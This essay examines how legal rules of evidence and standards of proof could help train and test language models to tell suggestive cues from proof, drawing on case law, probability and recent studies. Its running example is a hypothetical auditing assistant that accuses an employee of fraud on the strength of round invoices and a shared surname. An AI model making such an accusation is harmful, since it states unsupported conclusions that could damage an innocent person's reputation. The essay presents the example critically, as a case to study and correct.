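# Teaching and testing language models to tell appearance from proof, using legal standards of evidence

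## What it means for a model to mistake a cue for a fact

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and can then write, answer questions and work through documents. Organisations use these models for work that is largely judging evidence, such as reviewing payments or tracing the cause of a breakdown. A common mistake in this work is to treat a suggestive detail, a confident tone or a repeated claim as proof. Courts have long dealt with the same mistake in people through rules about how much can be inferred from indirect evidence, who has to prove what, and how sure one has to be. Some of those rules may be useful for training and testing models.

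Suppose a company uses a language model to audit its accounts. The model finds a series of invoices for round sums, all from one supplier who shares a surname with an employee. It reports that the employee is committing fraud.

The assistant observed some amounts and two matching names, which anyone with the ledger and a staff list can check. From these it inferred that the supplier and the employee are related, that the employee had some influence over the payments, that the supplier made up the figures, and that somebody meant to deceive the company. Nothing in the file establishes any of this. A monthly retainer is often a round sum, and many unrelated people share a surname. Fraud also has a demanding definition. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Procurement Fraud Handbook* (2012), a guide for auditors at the US government's purchasing agency, lists five elements at common law, none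 of which is proved by anything in the file: a false statement or the concealment of an important fact, knowledge that the statement is false, intent to deceive, reliance by the deceived party, and damage to that party.

The details still have some value. Training slides from NYSICA (2008), a New York association for internal-control staff, list round amounts and company names containing a personal name among the warning signs on a document. But the GSA Office of Inspector General calls such indicators "only characteristics of possible fraud". They can come from human error or incompetence, and an auditor can meet several in one audit and still find nothing fraudulent. The auditor's job is to find out what caused them. Under *Conducting the Engagement*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's standards for government audits, courts and other adjudicators, not auditors, determine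 whether an act is fraud. So the assistant had no grounds for the accusation, but it could properly have reported the round sums and the shared surname, and asked who approved the payments and what the company got for them.

From here on, a cue means a feature of the material that suggests a conclusion without establishing it. Some cues make the conclusion more likely, as a shared surname does for a family tie. Others, such as the confident tone of a memo, may not. Either way, the model's mistake is to state the conclusion as fact when the cue only suggests it.

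Models make this mistake on real files too. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, gave models case files from official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects. The model requests items of evidence, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and names what is missing. In one file, a small plane failed to climb on two takeoffs, then got about 20 feet up on its third and hit trees. A compression test after the accident found one weak cylinder, but the examiner ran it without oversight, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. A small model without special training took the cylinder reading as a sign of a serious engine defect and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much stronger model from Google, also closed the case, even though it wrote that the precise mechanical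 reason could not be determined.

Gemini named the right cause in 84% of 64 test cases, but it often overstated the evidence. Two other models judged its answers: GPT-6 Sol found overstatement in 91% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 55%. Gemini also reached a conclusion in 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. Even the 55% figure suggests that finding the right cause and knowing whether one has proved it are separate abilities.

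### Evidence and proof in court

In an American jury trial, a jury of ordinary citizens decides what happened. The judge decides questions of law and instructs the jurors in the rules they must apply. Courts publish standard wordings for these instructions. Several definitions below come from the set that the federal appeals court for the western United States, the Ninth Circuit, provides for its trial judges.

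Direct evidence, such as a witness's account of what she saw, proves a fact directly, while circumstantial evidence proves it only through an inference from some other fact. The Ninth Circuit's *6.8 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence* gives the example of someone who wakes up to wet pavement and may conclude that it rained in the night, though a garden hose left on would also explain the water. American law gives neither type of evidence more weight, and jurors may use either to prove any fact. The fraud report may therefore rely on circumstantial evidence, but its conclusion is speculation rather than reasonable inference because the proved facts do not support it.

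Probability theory has a way to express how far a piece of evidence should move someone. Odds are another way to write a probability: odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in favour for every four against, or 20%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

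Suppose the odds of rain on a given night are 1 to 4, rain always wets the pavement, and the pavement is also wet after one dry night in ten. The likelihood ratio for wet pavement is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, so seeing it raises the odds of rain to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. If someone left a hose running without regard to the weather, the pavement would be wet with or without rain, so the ratio would be 1 and the odds would return to 1 to 4. A cue misleads a person or a model when they react to it as though its ratio were high but it is close to 1.

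The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact is not proved. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* divides it into two parts. The burden of producing evidence requires a party to offer enough for a rational person to be able to find in its favour. The burden of persuasion requires it to convince whoever decides the facts. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove every element of the charge, and the defendant does not have to testify or present any evidence. Under the presumption of innocence, jurors must treat the defendant as innocent unless the government proves guilt. The Ninth Circuit's *6.2 Charge Against Defendant Not Evidence* begins by stating that the indictment, the formal accusation, "is not evidence", a point the auditing assistant could have used.

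How strongly a party must prove its case is a separate matter, the standard of proof. American courts commonly use three.

- Preponderance of the evidence means that the claim is "more probably true than not true", in the wording of the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*. It applies in ordinary civil disputes over money.
- Clear and convincing evidence must leave jurors with a firm belief that the claim is highly probable, under the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof*.
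- Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, must leave them "firmly convinced" of guilt, though not free of every possible doubt. The Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt* adds that a reasonable doubt may come from a lack of evidence but may not rest purely on speculation.

Courts use several standards of proof because some mistakes are more serious than others. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) explained for the US Supreme Court that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. The parties share that risk about equally in a private dispute over money, while society bears nearly all of it in a criminal trial. Burger gave civil allegations of fraud as a typical use of the middle standard, because the defendant could lose a reputation as well as money. In some American courts, then, the accusation against the employee would have to be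 shown to be more than just probably true, even if nobody faced prison.

### How models come to rely on cues

Developers first train a language model at length on general text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers measure the result with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model abstains when it says that it does not know, or that the evidence does not prove the point.

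Training favours whatever tends to lead to the right answer, including surface features that usually accompany it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, showed this with surnames. They invented 20,000 people, gave each of them six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on biographies of half of them. They also tied attributes to surnames. With an adjustable probability ρ, the surname determined the attribute, and otherwise they drew it at random. At ρ = 0.9, a guess from the surname alone is right at least nine times in ten, so a model that learns to guess this way does well in training.

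As ρ rose, the models became worse at recalling facts about people in their training data. The researchers had also fine-tuned them to answer "I don't know" about strangers, and they did so less often as ρ rose. Larger models, up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were no better. Looking for signs of uncertainty did not help catch the false answers, because the models gave them with confidence.

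These were small, purpose-built models. Wang and colleagues could not set the strength of the association in full-scale models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, so they instead measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The models were more confident and consistent when the names appeared together more often, even when the answers were wrong. This evidence is weaker, because names that often appear together often do belong together.

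Reinforcement learning can have the same effect on what a model does. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers trained agents, models that can use tools such as a search engine, on factual questions and maths problems, and put an irrelevant marker into the factual questions. The agents learned to treat the marker as a reason to search. When the marker appeared in a set of maths problems, where searching does not help, unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 points. In the reverse experiment, the researchers put markers suggestive of programming into the maths problems, which had little effect on how the agents handled factual questions. Agents therefore do not learn every cue that happens to accompany the right action.

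The auditing assistant could have learned its habit in a similar way, if round sums and shared surnames appear in its training text mostly in stories about real frauds. News reports, complaints and online arguments probably make this worse, though this is conjecture. They often state an allegation as if it were settled, and a model that learns to continue such text would learn to do the same.

### Why the law might help

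A high score doesn't show that a model used the evidence, because a cue alone can be enough to produce one. In Bi and colleagues' data, most US aviation and vehicle-defect cases end undetermined, while most cases from transport and chemical-safety boards end with a cause. A rule based only on a file's source scores 83.0 on the decision whether to close a case, compared with 79.3 for Gemini and 50 for always or never closing.

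An assistant that puts the chance of fraud at 60%, and is right in 60% of such cases, is well calibrated but still has to decide what to write in its report. Courts have a default for uncertain cases. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove* (2025), the state's standard instruction for civil juries, jurors who cannot decide whether something is more likely true than not must conclude that the party "did not prove it". As Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, a judge cannot decline to rule because the facts are unclear, and burden-of-proof rules resolve cases where the evidence is inconclusive. A model that followed such rules would give a more exact answer than one that simply abstained when unsure. Graders can mark "not proved" right or wrong when the standard and burden of proof are stated, whereas ordinary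 scoring often gives a model no credit for admitting ignorance and so rewards guessing.

The legal standard also rises with the stakes. A 60% chance that a claim is true would be enough in an ordinary dispute over money but far too low for a criminal conviction. A plain accuracy score, by contrast, counts a false accusation and a missed fraud as one error each. When evidence is weak or tainted, a judge can keep it from the jury or give a limiting instruction, which is a direction to use the evidence for one purpose only or to disregard it. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model could follow such a direction.

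Linna and Linna argue that fine-tuning on legal texts does not help a model work out whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time, because that is a question about everyday facts. This seems right, since legal rules might teach a model when to hold back a conclusion but would not show it which conclusion is true. It is also unclear how much the rules help people. Burger conceded in 1979 that there were no directly relevant empirical studies of what jurors understand about the differences between the three standards of proof.

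Two searches of recent preprints found no study that trains a model on legal standards of evidence and then tests the effect on other material, though a few come close. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes models that score legal answers, trained mainly on criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria. One of them improved by 16.2 percentage points on questions about US housing statutes but by only 4.3 on American bar-exam questions, and both tests cover only law. *EvidenceRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward answers based on the evidence supplied, in medicine and on bar-exam questions, but does not apply a standard of proof. Bi and colleagues came closest. They fine-tuned a model of nine billion parameters on worked investigations and cut its rate of overstatement from 97% to 35%. The same training also made the model less likely to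 reach conclusions that the evidence did support. Of the cases it should have closed, it closed 45%, down from 81%.

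## How the law reasons from circumstantial evidence

English-speaking courts have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether jurors need a special warning about circumstantial evidence. A warning strong enough to stop jurors from drawing unsupported conclusions may also stop them from drawing supported ones. Bi and colleagues met the same difficulty in training their model.

### The only rational conclusion

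In 1838 a man stood trial in Liverpool for robbing and murdering a woman on her way home from market. Berger, in *The Rule in Hodge’s Case* (2005), sets out the evidence, all of it circumstantial. The man knew her. Witnesses saw him near the lane where she died shortly before the killing, and some hours later saw him a few miles away, burying what turned out to be roughly the amount of money she was supposed to have been carrying. Four other people had been in the same lane at about the same time.

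The judge, Baron Alderson, told the jurors that the facts had to be consistent with the man's guilt and also "inconsistent with any other rational conclusion". He warned them that people look for facts that fit a theory and often distort them slightly to make them fit. He added that a single circumstance inconsistent with guilt mattered more than all the rest, and the jury acquitted the man.

Berger defends the warning by counting the places where a juror can go wrong. If a witness testifies that she saw the accused shoot the victim, jurors only have to decide whether to believe her. If she saw him running away with a smoking gun, they can believe every word and still be wrong about who fired it, because he may have found the victim, picked up the gun and run for help. Alderson worried that jurors would settle on guilt and never think of an innocent explanation.

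The U.S. Supreme Court refused to require such a warning in *Holland v. United States* (1954), a tax case. The government had calculated that the Hollands, a married couple, grew about $32,000 richer in 1948 but reported $10,211 in taxable income that year. They replied that they had saved $104,000 in cash before 1933 and kept it. The government had no direct evidence against this, so it argued that people with so much cash would not have lost their furniture over an unpaid balance of $92.20, or lived apart for some eight years to save money.

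The trial judge had declined to tell the jury that circumstantial evidence must exclude every reasonable hypothesis other than guilt. Justice Clark, writing for the Supreme Court, agreed. He held that jurors who are properly instructed on reasonable doubt do not need this additional instruction, which he called "confusing and incorrect". Circumstantial evidence can point to a wholly wrong result, but so can testimony, and jurors use their experience to weigh the chance of error in both. Britain's House of Lords took the same view in *McGreevy v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1973).

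But Clark did not think it was safe to infer crime from wealth alone. Gifts, loans and inheritances also make people richer, and an honest person may be unable to reconstruct their finances. He also worried about jurors who take charts into the jury room, because "bare figures have a way of acquiring an existence of their own". He therefore required investigators to check any lead from the taxpayer that they could reasonably check and that would establish innocence if true. If they don't, the judge may treat the lead as true and end the case. The government also had to show a likely source of taxable income. In the Hollands' case this was their hotel, where business seemed to be growing although reported profits were about a quarter of the previous owner's. Clark upheld the convictions. He had dropped Alderson's wording but kept much of its substance, since somebody still had to rule out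 the reasonable innocent explanations.

Canadian courts went on to consider how much support an innocent explanation needs. A repair technician found child pornography on Oswald Villaroman's laptop, and the main question at trial was whether Villaroman had knowingly possessed it. The trial judge convicted him, remarking that there was no evidence for the innocent scenarios. An appeal court acquitted him because it thought this remark had required the accused to prove something. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Villaroman* (2016), Justice Cromwell agreed with the appeal court about the law. He rejected the requirement in some older decisions that innocent explanations rest on proven facts. An explanation can instead rest on a gap in the evidence, if it is reasonable in light of logic and experience. He still set the acquittal aside, because the trial judge's reasons as a whole were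 based on the right test and the verdict was reasonable. Law360 Canada's *Manitoba Court of Appeal addresses reasonable inferences in murder decision* (2024) still gives the older wording, which requires proven facts, as the rule in Hodge's Case.

Cromwell also answered Clark by distinguishing an instruction on reasonable doubt, which tells jurors how sure they must be, from a warning about circumstantial evidence. The warning concerns how they become sure, and in particular the risk that they "fill in the blanks" without noticing. Canadian judges do not have to use any set wording, but Cromwell thought that some such warning would generally help.

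Although their instructions differ, courts in all of these countries agree that a juror who sees a reasonable innocent explanation should have a reasonable doubt. They disagree about whether judges should tell jurors to look for one. In Australia, Queensland Courts' *Circumstantial Evidence* (2025) still has judges tell the jury that guilt must be the only rational inference, but describes this as another way to convey what reasonable doubt means. Cromwell's argument is stronger in principle, since a juror can feel completely sure only because the alternative never occurred to her, and telling her to be sure doesn't prompt her to consider it. Finding out whether the warning changes verdicts requires experiments on jurors.

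His version also suits a language model better, because a reader can check which other explanations the auditing assistant listed and which fact, if any, ruled out each. It would be hard to check whether the assistant was "firmly convinced" that the employee committed fraud.

### Where inference turns into speculation

In *Caswell v Powell Duffryn Associated Collieries* (1940), the House of Lords had to decide whether a young man killed by machinery at a colliery had been careless. He was alone, so nobody could describe the accident. Lord Wright held that an inference must start from proved facts, and that without them there is only conjecture. Inferences from proved facts range from almost as certain as observation to merely probable. The employers had to prove that the man had been careless, and they failed to do so.

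A text for British tribunals from the Legal Action Group, a legal charity, distinguishes inference from speculation in nearly the same way. Under its definition, an inference must be drawn from another fact or from how a party has behaved in the proceedings, and anything else is "mere speculation". According to the same text, direct evidence rarely establishes a person's state of mind. Because fraud requires an intent to deceive, an auditor who refused to infer anything could almost never find fraud.

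Wright demanded proved facts and Cromwell did not, but their positions are consistent because the requirement depends on who has the burden of proof. The prosecution cannot use a gap in the evidence to prove an element of the crime, but the defence can point to the same gap as a reason for doubt. If the invoice file contains no contract, for example, that does not prove that the supplier did no work. A manager may have agreed a monthly retainer over the phone, and nobody has to prove that call for the assistant to hold back its accusation. But it would be speculation to suggest that a competitor broke into the accounts system and planted the invoices, because neither the file nor ordinary experience gives any reason to think so.

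Cromwell conceded that this line is not always easy to draw. One of the two formulas he found most useful comes from a 1936 Australian case, *Martin v Osborne*. It requires that, in the ordinary course of human affairs, the proved facts go together with the fact in question so regularly that nobody could reasonably suppose the contrary. The formula helps to expose the generalisation behind an inference. The assistant's first step assumed that two people with the same surname, one of whom invoices the other's employer, are probably relatives. That may well be right for a rare surname in a small town, but it is wrong for the name Smith in London, so the rest of the accusation fails too.

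Appeal courts ask a weaker question, which is whether the available evidence is sufficient to settle the matter under the stated standard. In *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), a man admitted shooting a woman but said he had been too drunk to plan it. Justice Stewart, writing for the US Supreme Court, asked whether any rational person, viewing the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, could have found every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court upheld the conviction and, relying on *Holland*, declined to require the prosecution to rule out every hypothesis except guilt.

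Two juries can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence without either being irrational. Cromwell accepted that another judge might have acquitted Villaroman. This limits how court records can be used as the answer key for a test of models. A conviction upheld on appeal shows that the evidence permitted a guilty verdict, but a model that answers "not proved" on the same file has not necessarily made a mistake. A reversal for insufficient evidence is a much more reliable label, because the appeal court has held that no rational jury could convict.

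### Chains and cables

Real case files hold several pieces of evidence, and their combined strength depends on how they connect. In *Regina v Exall And Others* (1866), the English judge Pollock told a jury that circumstantial evidence is like a rope of several cords. One cord might be too weak to hold the weight, but three together may be strong enough. He rejected lawyers' earlier comparison to a chain, which drops its load when one link breaks.

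Each picture fits some cases, and the High Court of Australia explained which in *Shepherd v The Queen* (1990), after its own earlier decision had caused confusion. In that earlier case, *Chamberlain* (1984), the prosecution alleged that Lindy Chamberlain had cut her baby's throat in the family car, and it relied partly on disputed tests for traces of blood. Two of the judges wrote that jurors may not infer guilt from a fact unless they are satisfied of that fact beyond reasonable doubt. Taken literally, this would forbid jurors to add up many facts that are each only probable. Justice Deane, dissenting, wrote that if guilt depends on four matters, the prosecution must prove all four beyond reasonable doubt. But if any one of two hundred matters would establish guilt, and each is more likely true than not, he thought it would be absurd to make the jury disregard every one that falls short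 of the criminal standard.

Shepherd appealed against his conviction for conspiring to import heroin. Undercover officers testified that they had heard him take instructions, accomplices implicated him, and the prosecution traced money that it said came from the scheme. Justice Dawson held that an intermediate fact must be proved beyond reasonable doubt only if it is an indispensable link in the reasoning, not if it is one of several "strands in a cable". None of the three kinds of evidence was indispensable, so the jury could consider them together. Hamer's *The Continuing Saga of the Chamberlain Direction* (1997) welcomes the distinction but argues that Dawson should have overruled *Chamberlain* instead of presenting the two decisions as consistent. Canadian courts also consider circumstantial evidence as a whole. In *R. v. Youssef* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a bank robber's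 convictions because the combined evidence excluded any reasonable alternative to guilt.

Hamer illustrates the difference with arithmetic from another Australian judge, Justice Roden. If a conclusion requires three independent facts, each with a probability of 90%, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Requiring a fourth such fact lowers it to about 66%. If any one of the three would be enough on its own, the probability that at least one is true is 99.9%. A chain of uncertain links is normally weaker than any single link. As Hamer points out, the saying that a chain is as strong as its weakest link ignores the doubts about all the other links.

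The accusation against the employee depends on four steps, from the family tie to the intent to deceive. If each step has an 80% probability, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability that all four are true is 41%. The accusation would probably be false, even though each step would be more likely true than not. This is easy to miss in a fluent report, because a reader who accepts each sentence in turn rarely goes back to multiply the probabilities.

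A single step in a chain of inference may rest on several pieces of evidence taken together. A shared surname alone proves little about a family tie, but combined with a shared home address and a wedding photograph, it may be enough to prove one.

### Five cues in the invoice file

Hamer models the cable by giving each strand a likelihood ratio, like those in the rain example. He does not assume anyone can measure these ratios in a real trial, and he defends the model as a simplification. The numbers below are invented to simplify in the same way.

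Suppose 10% of the supplier relationships that reach an auditor are fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 9. The auditor may find up to five cues: round sums, a shared surname, consecutive invoice numbers, no purchase order and a residential address. Each cue is three times as likely in a fraudulent relationship as in an honest one.

| Cues found | Odds of fraud | Probability of fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
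| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 243 to 9 | 96% |

No single cue raises the probability of fraud above 25%, but the five together raise it to 96%. An assistant that dismissed each cue separately because it had an innocent explanation would miss their combined weight. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only 1% of supplier relationships were fraudulent, the same five cues would give 71%. Hamer notes that the choice of starting odds matters less as evidence accumulates, but here it still matters after five cues. Whether 96% would justify a finding of fraud is a separate question about the threshold of proof.

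The calculation multiplies by three at every step, and this is where it assumes independence. The proper ratio for the second cue takes the first as already known:

ratio for cue 2 = P(cue 2, given fraud and cue 1) ÷ P(cue 2, given no fraud and cue 1)

The ratio for the third cue is calculated given the first two, and so on for later cues. The ratio stays at three only if finding one cue makes the next no more or less likely, both among fraudulent suppliers and among honest ones.

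Five reports are weaker evidence than the five cues if four of them only repeat the first. Suppose a clerk remarks that the supplier looks suspicious. A manager puts the remark in an email, and it is repeated in the minutes of a meeting, a list of risks and a memo to the auditors. If the clerk's remark is three times as likely when there is fraud, it raises the probability from 10% to 25%. Once the clerk has spoken, the four documents would exist whether or not the clerk was right, so each has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the probability stays near 25%. It might rise slightly if the manager checked something before writing. A model that counts the remark and the four documents as five separate reports arrives at 96%.

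Five cues that an auditor observes separately can still depend on one another if they share an innocent cause. Suppose a fifth of honest suppliers are one-person businesses on a monthly retainer, run by relatives whom employees have openly declared. These suppliers all show all five cues, and other honest suppliers show none. Fraudulent suppliers show each cue 60% of the time, independently. Each cue alone is still three times as likely under fraud, 60% against 20%. But all five appear together in 20% of honest suppliers and only about 8% of fraudulent ones, so finding all five lowers the probability of fraud from 10% to about 4%.

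That example is extreme, and real suppliers would fall between it and the table, but it explains why Clark cared so much about checking leads. Asking the employee's manager whether a declared relative is on a retainer could be more useful than finding another five cues.

### Keeping misleading evidence from the jury

Judges also do some of this weighing. When the parties dispute an item of evidence, the judge can decide whether the jury may hear it. Six of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, address mistakes that a model can also make.

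| Rule | What it requires | The mistake it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | The item must make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable | Reacting to a detail that is equally likely either way |
| Unfair prejudice | The judge may exclude a relevant item if the danger that it will mislead or inflame the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof | Letting disgust, sympathy or vividness do the work of evidence |
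| Character | Parties generally may not use a person's character to show that they acted in keeping with it on one occasion | Inferring what someone did from the sort of person they seem to be |
| Hearsay | Parties generally may not use a statement from outside the hearing to prove that what it asserts is true | Treating a repeated claim as an observation |
| Personal knowledge | An ordinary witness must have perceived what they testify about | Mistaking a confident assertion for knowledge |
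| Authentication | The party offering an item must give enough support for a finding that it is what they say it is | Taking a document's appearance as proof of its origin |

Evidence can be relevant even if it proves little. Hamer gives the example of a murder defendant who was one of four people due to inherit from the victim. The inheritance is relevant because it makes guilt more likely than before, but on that evidence alone the probability of guilt is at most one in four. The shared surname in the invoice file would also be relevant. Because so much evidence meets this standard, judges need the power to exclude an item whose influence on the jury would far exceed its value as proof.

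The character rule shows the difference between worthless evidence and evidence that people overrate. Suppose the company once disciplined the employee for padding an expense claim. People who have cheated before may well be more likely to cheat again, so the likelihood ratio is probably above 1. But jurors may treat the old offence as proof of the new one, or convict the employee for having got away with something earlier. The prosecution may still use the incident for another purpose, such as showing that the employee knew how to get around the approval system. The judge can then give a limiting instruction.

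Witnesses misperceive, forget, express themselves badly and lie. Cross-examination by the opposing lawyer is supposed to expose these problems. When a witness repeats what a colleague said, the lawyer can question only the witness. The rule against hearsay therefore also protects jurors from the mistake with the clerk's remark, where one unexamined observation looks like five. But the rule has many exceptions, and teaching a model a simplified version would do harm. For example, an invoice is hearsay when a party uses it to prove that the supplier did the work, but courts regularly admit invoices under an exception for routine business records. A model that learned to disregard all hearsay would have to disregard these records, including the ledger.

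Authentication can catch a forged cue, such as a copied official letterhead, but not a genuine object that somebody has planted. Smith (2019) quotes the judge Lord Normand, who in a 1952 case recalled the biblical story of Joseph. Joseph has his own silver cup hidden in the sack of his youngest brother, Benjamin, and the other brothers "too hastily assumed" that Benjamin had stolen it. The cup was really Joseph's and was really found in the sack, so authenticating it would not have exposed the mistake. The brothers needed to ask how else the cup might have got there, so Alderson's warning applies here too.

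These rules rely on a judge to screen disputed evidence before the jury sees it. A model working through a file usually has no one to do this, and it has read the inflammatory memo before anyone can remove it. Berger, drawing on the legal historian Mirjan Damaška, writes that English rules of evidence developed partly to influence "occasional, amateur triers of fact". At about the same time, in the late eighteenth century, continental Europe abandoned its fixed ranking of kinds of proof and left the weight of evidence to whoever decided the case. Critics had argued that the value of evidence depends too much on the particular case for general rules to fix it in advance. The same objection applies to a model that follows exclusion rules mechanically. The right-hand column of the table is probably more useful for training and testing than the middle one, because the mistakes are the same whether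 or not anyone can exclude the evidence.

Other rules deliberately keep out good evidence. American courts often exclude evidence from unlawful searches, mainly to deter the police from making them. Drugs found in such a search prove as much as drugs found with a warrant. Villaroman's case went back to the appeal court on a similar question, whether the search of his laptop had violated his rights. Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential conversations, even those that may well reveal the truth, so that people can speak freely to their lawyers. American jurors may not treat a defendant's choice not to testify as evidence of guilt, because he has a right to remain silent. Rules against using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence exist largely so that owners will not be afraid to make the repairs.

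A few exclusion rules serve both accuracy and other goals. The limits on hearsay in American criminal trials partly reflect a defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him, and the character rule partly reflects the idea that a trial should concern one act and not a whole life. A model trained on exclusion decisions that aren't sorted by purpose would wrongly learn that an unlawfully seized ledger is weak evidence of what the ledger records. Rules that exclude reliable evidence could still be used to test whether a model obeys an instruction to disregard something. That test needs its own score, because a model that correctly follows an instruction to ignore a reliable document may give a less accurate answer.

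## How much proof is enough: error costs, thresholds and their critics

In the invented invoice file, five independent cues raised the probability of fraud to 96%. Whether that is enough to accuse the employee depends partly on how much worse it would be to accuse an innocent person than to miss a real fraud. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, turns this comparison into a probability threshold. Many philosophers of law object that a claim can pass any such threshold and still be unproved.

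### A threshold from the cost of mistakes

Let p be the probability that the employee committed fraud, C1 the cost of a false accusation and C2 the cost of missing a real fraud. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. An accusation does harm only if the employee is innocent, which has a probability of 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Holding back does harm only if the employee is guilty, so its expected cost is p × C2. Accusing is the less costly choice when

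(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which rearranges to

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is 50%, which matches the preponderance standard. The American law professor John Kaplan applied decision theory to trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Some methods of training models to abstain use scoring rules of the same form.

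For criminal trials, lawyers usually weigh false convictions against false acquittals using a ratio from William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist. He wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), notes that judges in some surveys interpret proof beyond reasonable doubt as roughly this threshold.

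According to *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously*, John Adams used five instead of ten when he defended the soldiers tried for the Boston Massacre in 1770, and other writers have mentioned 20 and even 99.

| How many times worse a false conviction is | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 (Adams) | 83% |
| 10 (Blackstone) | 91% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

The invoice file with all five cues passes every threshold except the last. With four cues it reaches 90%, which meets Adams's threshold but falls just short of Blackstone's.

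These ratios describe how bad each kind of mistake is, not how many of each a court will make. Suppose a well-calibrated model reviews 100 files that each have a 95% probability of fraud and another 100 that each have a 5% probability. With a threshold of 91%, it accuses everyone in the first group, five of whom are innocent, and nobody in the second, five of whom are guilty, so it makes one false accusation for every missed fraud. If the second group had contained 1,000 files, the same rule would have missed 50 frauds, or ten for every false accusation. The false guilty rate, the share of innocent cases that a system judges guilty, would have fallen from 5% to about 0.5%. The threshold alone doesn't determine how often a model accuses innocent people, so a tester has to measure it.

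The costs are disputed. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that courts underrate C2, the cost of a false acquittal, because a guilty person who goes free may hurt somebody else. He cited American evidence that people are much more likely to be victims of a violent repeat offender than to be falsely convicted. At one point he suggested a criminal threshold of around 65%, which treats a false conviction as less than twice as bad as a false acquittal. Ross reports that critics have attacked Laudan's use of the statistics, but thinks the reasoning would be troubling even if the statistics were right.

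Ross objects that the costs vary from one crime to another. It may be better to free ten murderers than to execute one innocent person, but it is much less plausible that freeing them is better than fining an innocent person £100 for stealing a chocolate bar. The formula can also lower the standard for the most serious crimes. If murderers reoffended often and long sentences deterred them, C2 would be very large, and a court might need less evidence for murder than for petty theft, which Ross finds perverse. He would raise the standard as the punishment gets harsher but ignore what the accused might do if released, because a court that convicts someone tells the community that it may blame that person for a particular past act.

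The same problem would arise if the auditing assistant chose its own error costs. It could justify an accusation on weak evidence by assuming that an undetected fraud would ruin the company. It is safer for the people responsible for the audit to set the standard before the assistant sees the file.

### Why "not proved" does not mean "false"

The formula compares only two options, accusing someone and holding back. Because the burden of proof makes acquittal the default, a court with a 91% threshold acquits a defendant whose probability of guilt is 85%, just as it acquits one whose probability is 2%.

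Because the default depends on the standard, the same evidence can lead to different verdicts. Ross mentions defendants acquitted of sexual assault in criminal court and then held liable for it in civil court. An 85% probability that the defendant committed the assault would justify both verdicts.

A model that writes "no fraud occurred" has therefore made a separate claim that needs its own support. With one cue in the invoice file, the probability of fraud was 25%. The model should report that the file does not prove fraud, even to the civil standard, but should not write that the employee has been cleared. If the supplier sued the company over an unpaid invoice, the supplier would have to prove that it did the work. The same thin file could easily leave both the fraud and the work unproved.

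### How courts treat the standards

In 1967 a New York family court judge had to decide whether a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed, but replied that the statute required a preponderance "and a preponderance it is". He sent the boy to a training school for 18 months, and the state could extend the stay until the boy turned 18.

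In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact necessary to the crime, for children as well as adults. New York's highest court had suggested that the difference between this standard and preponderance of the evidence was only "tenuous". Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, replied that the difference had decided this case.

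Justice Harlan agreed with the result and, citing Kaplan, gave the reasoning about the consequences of error that Burger later drew on in *Addington*. He also warned against reading "preponderance" as an instruction to see which side has produced more evidence, when the question is what the judge or juror believes most probably happened. A model that finds for whichever side has more documents makes the mistake Harlan described.

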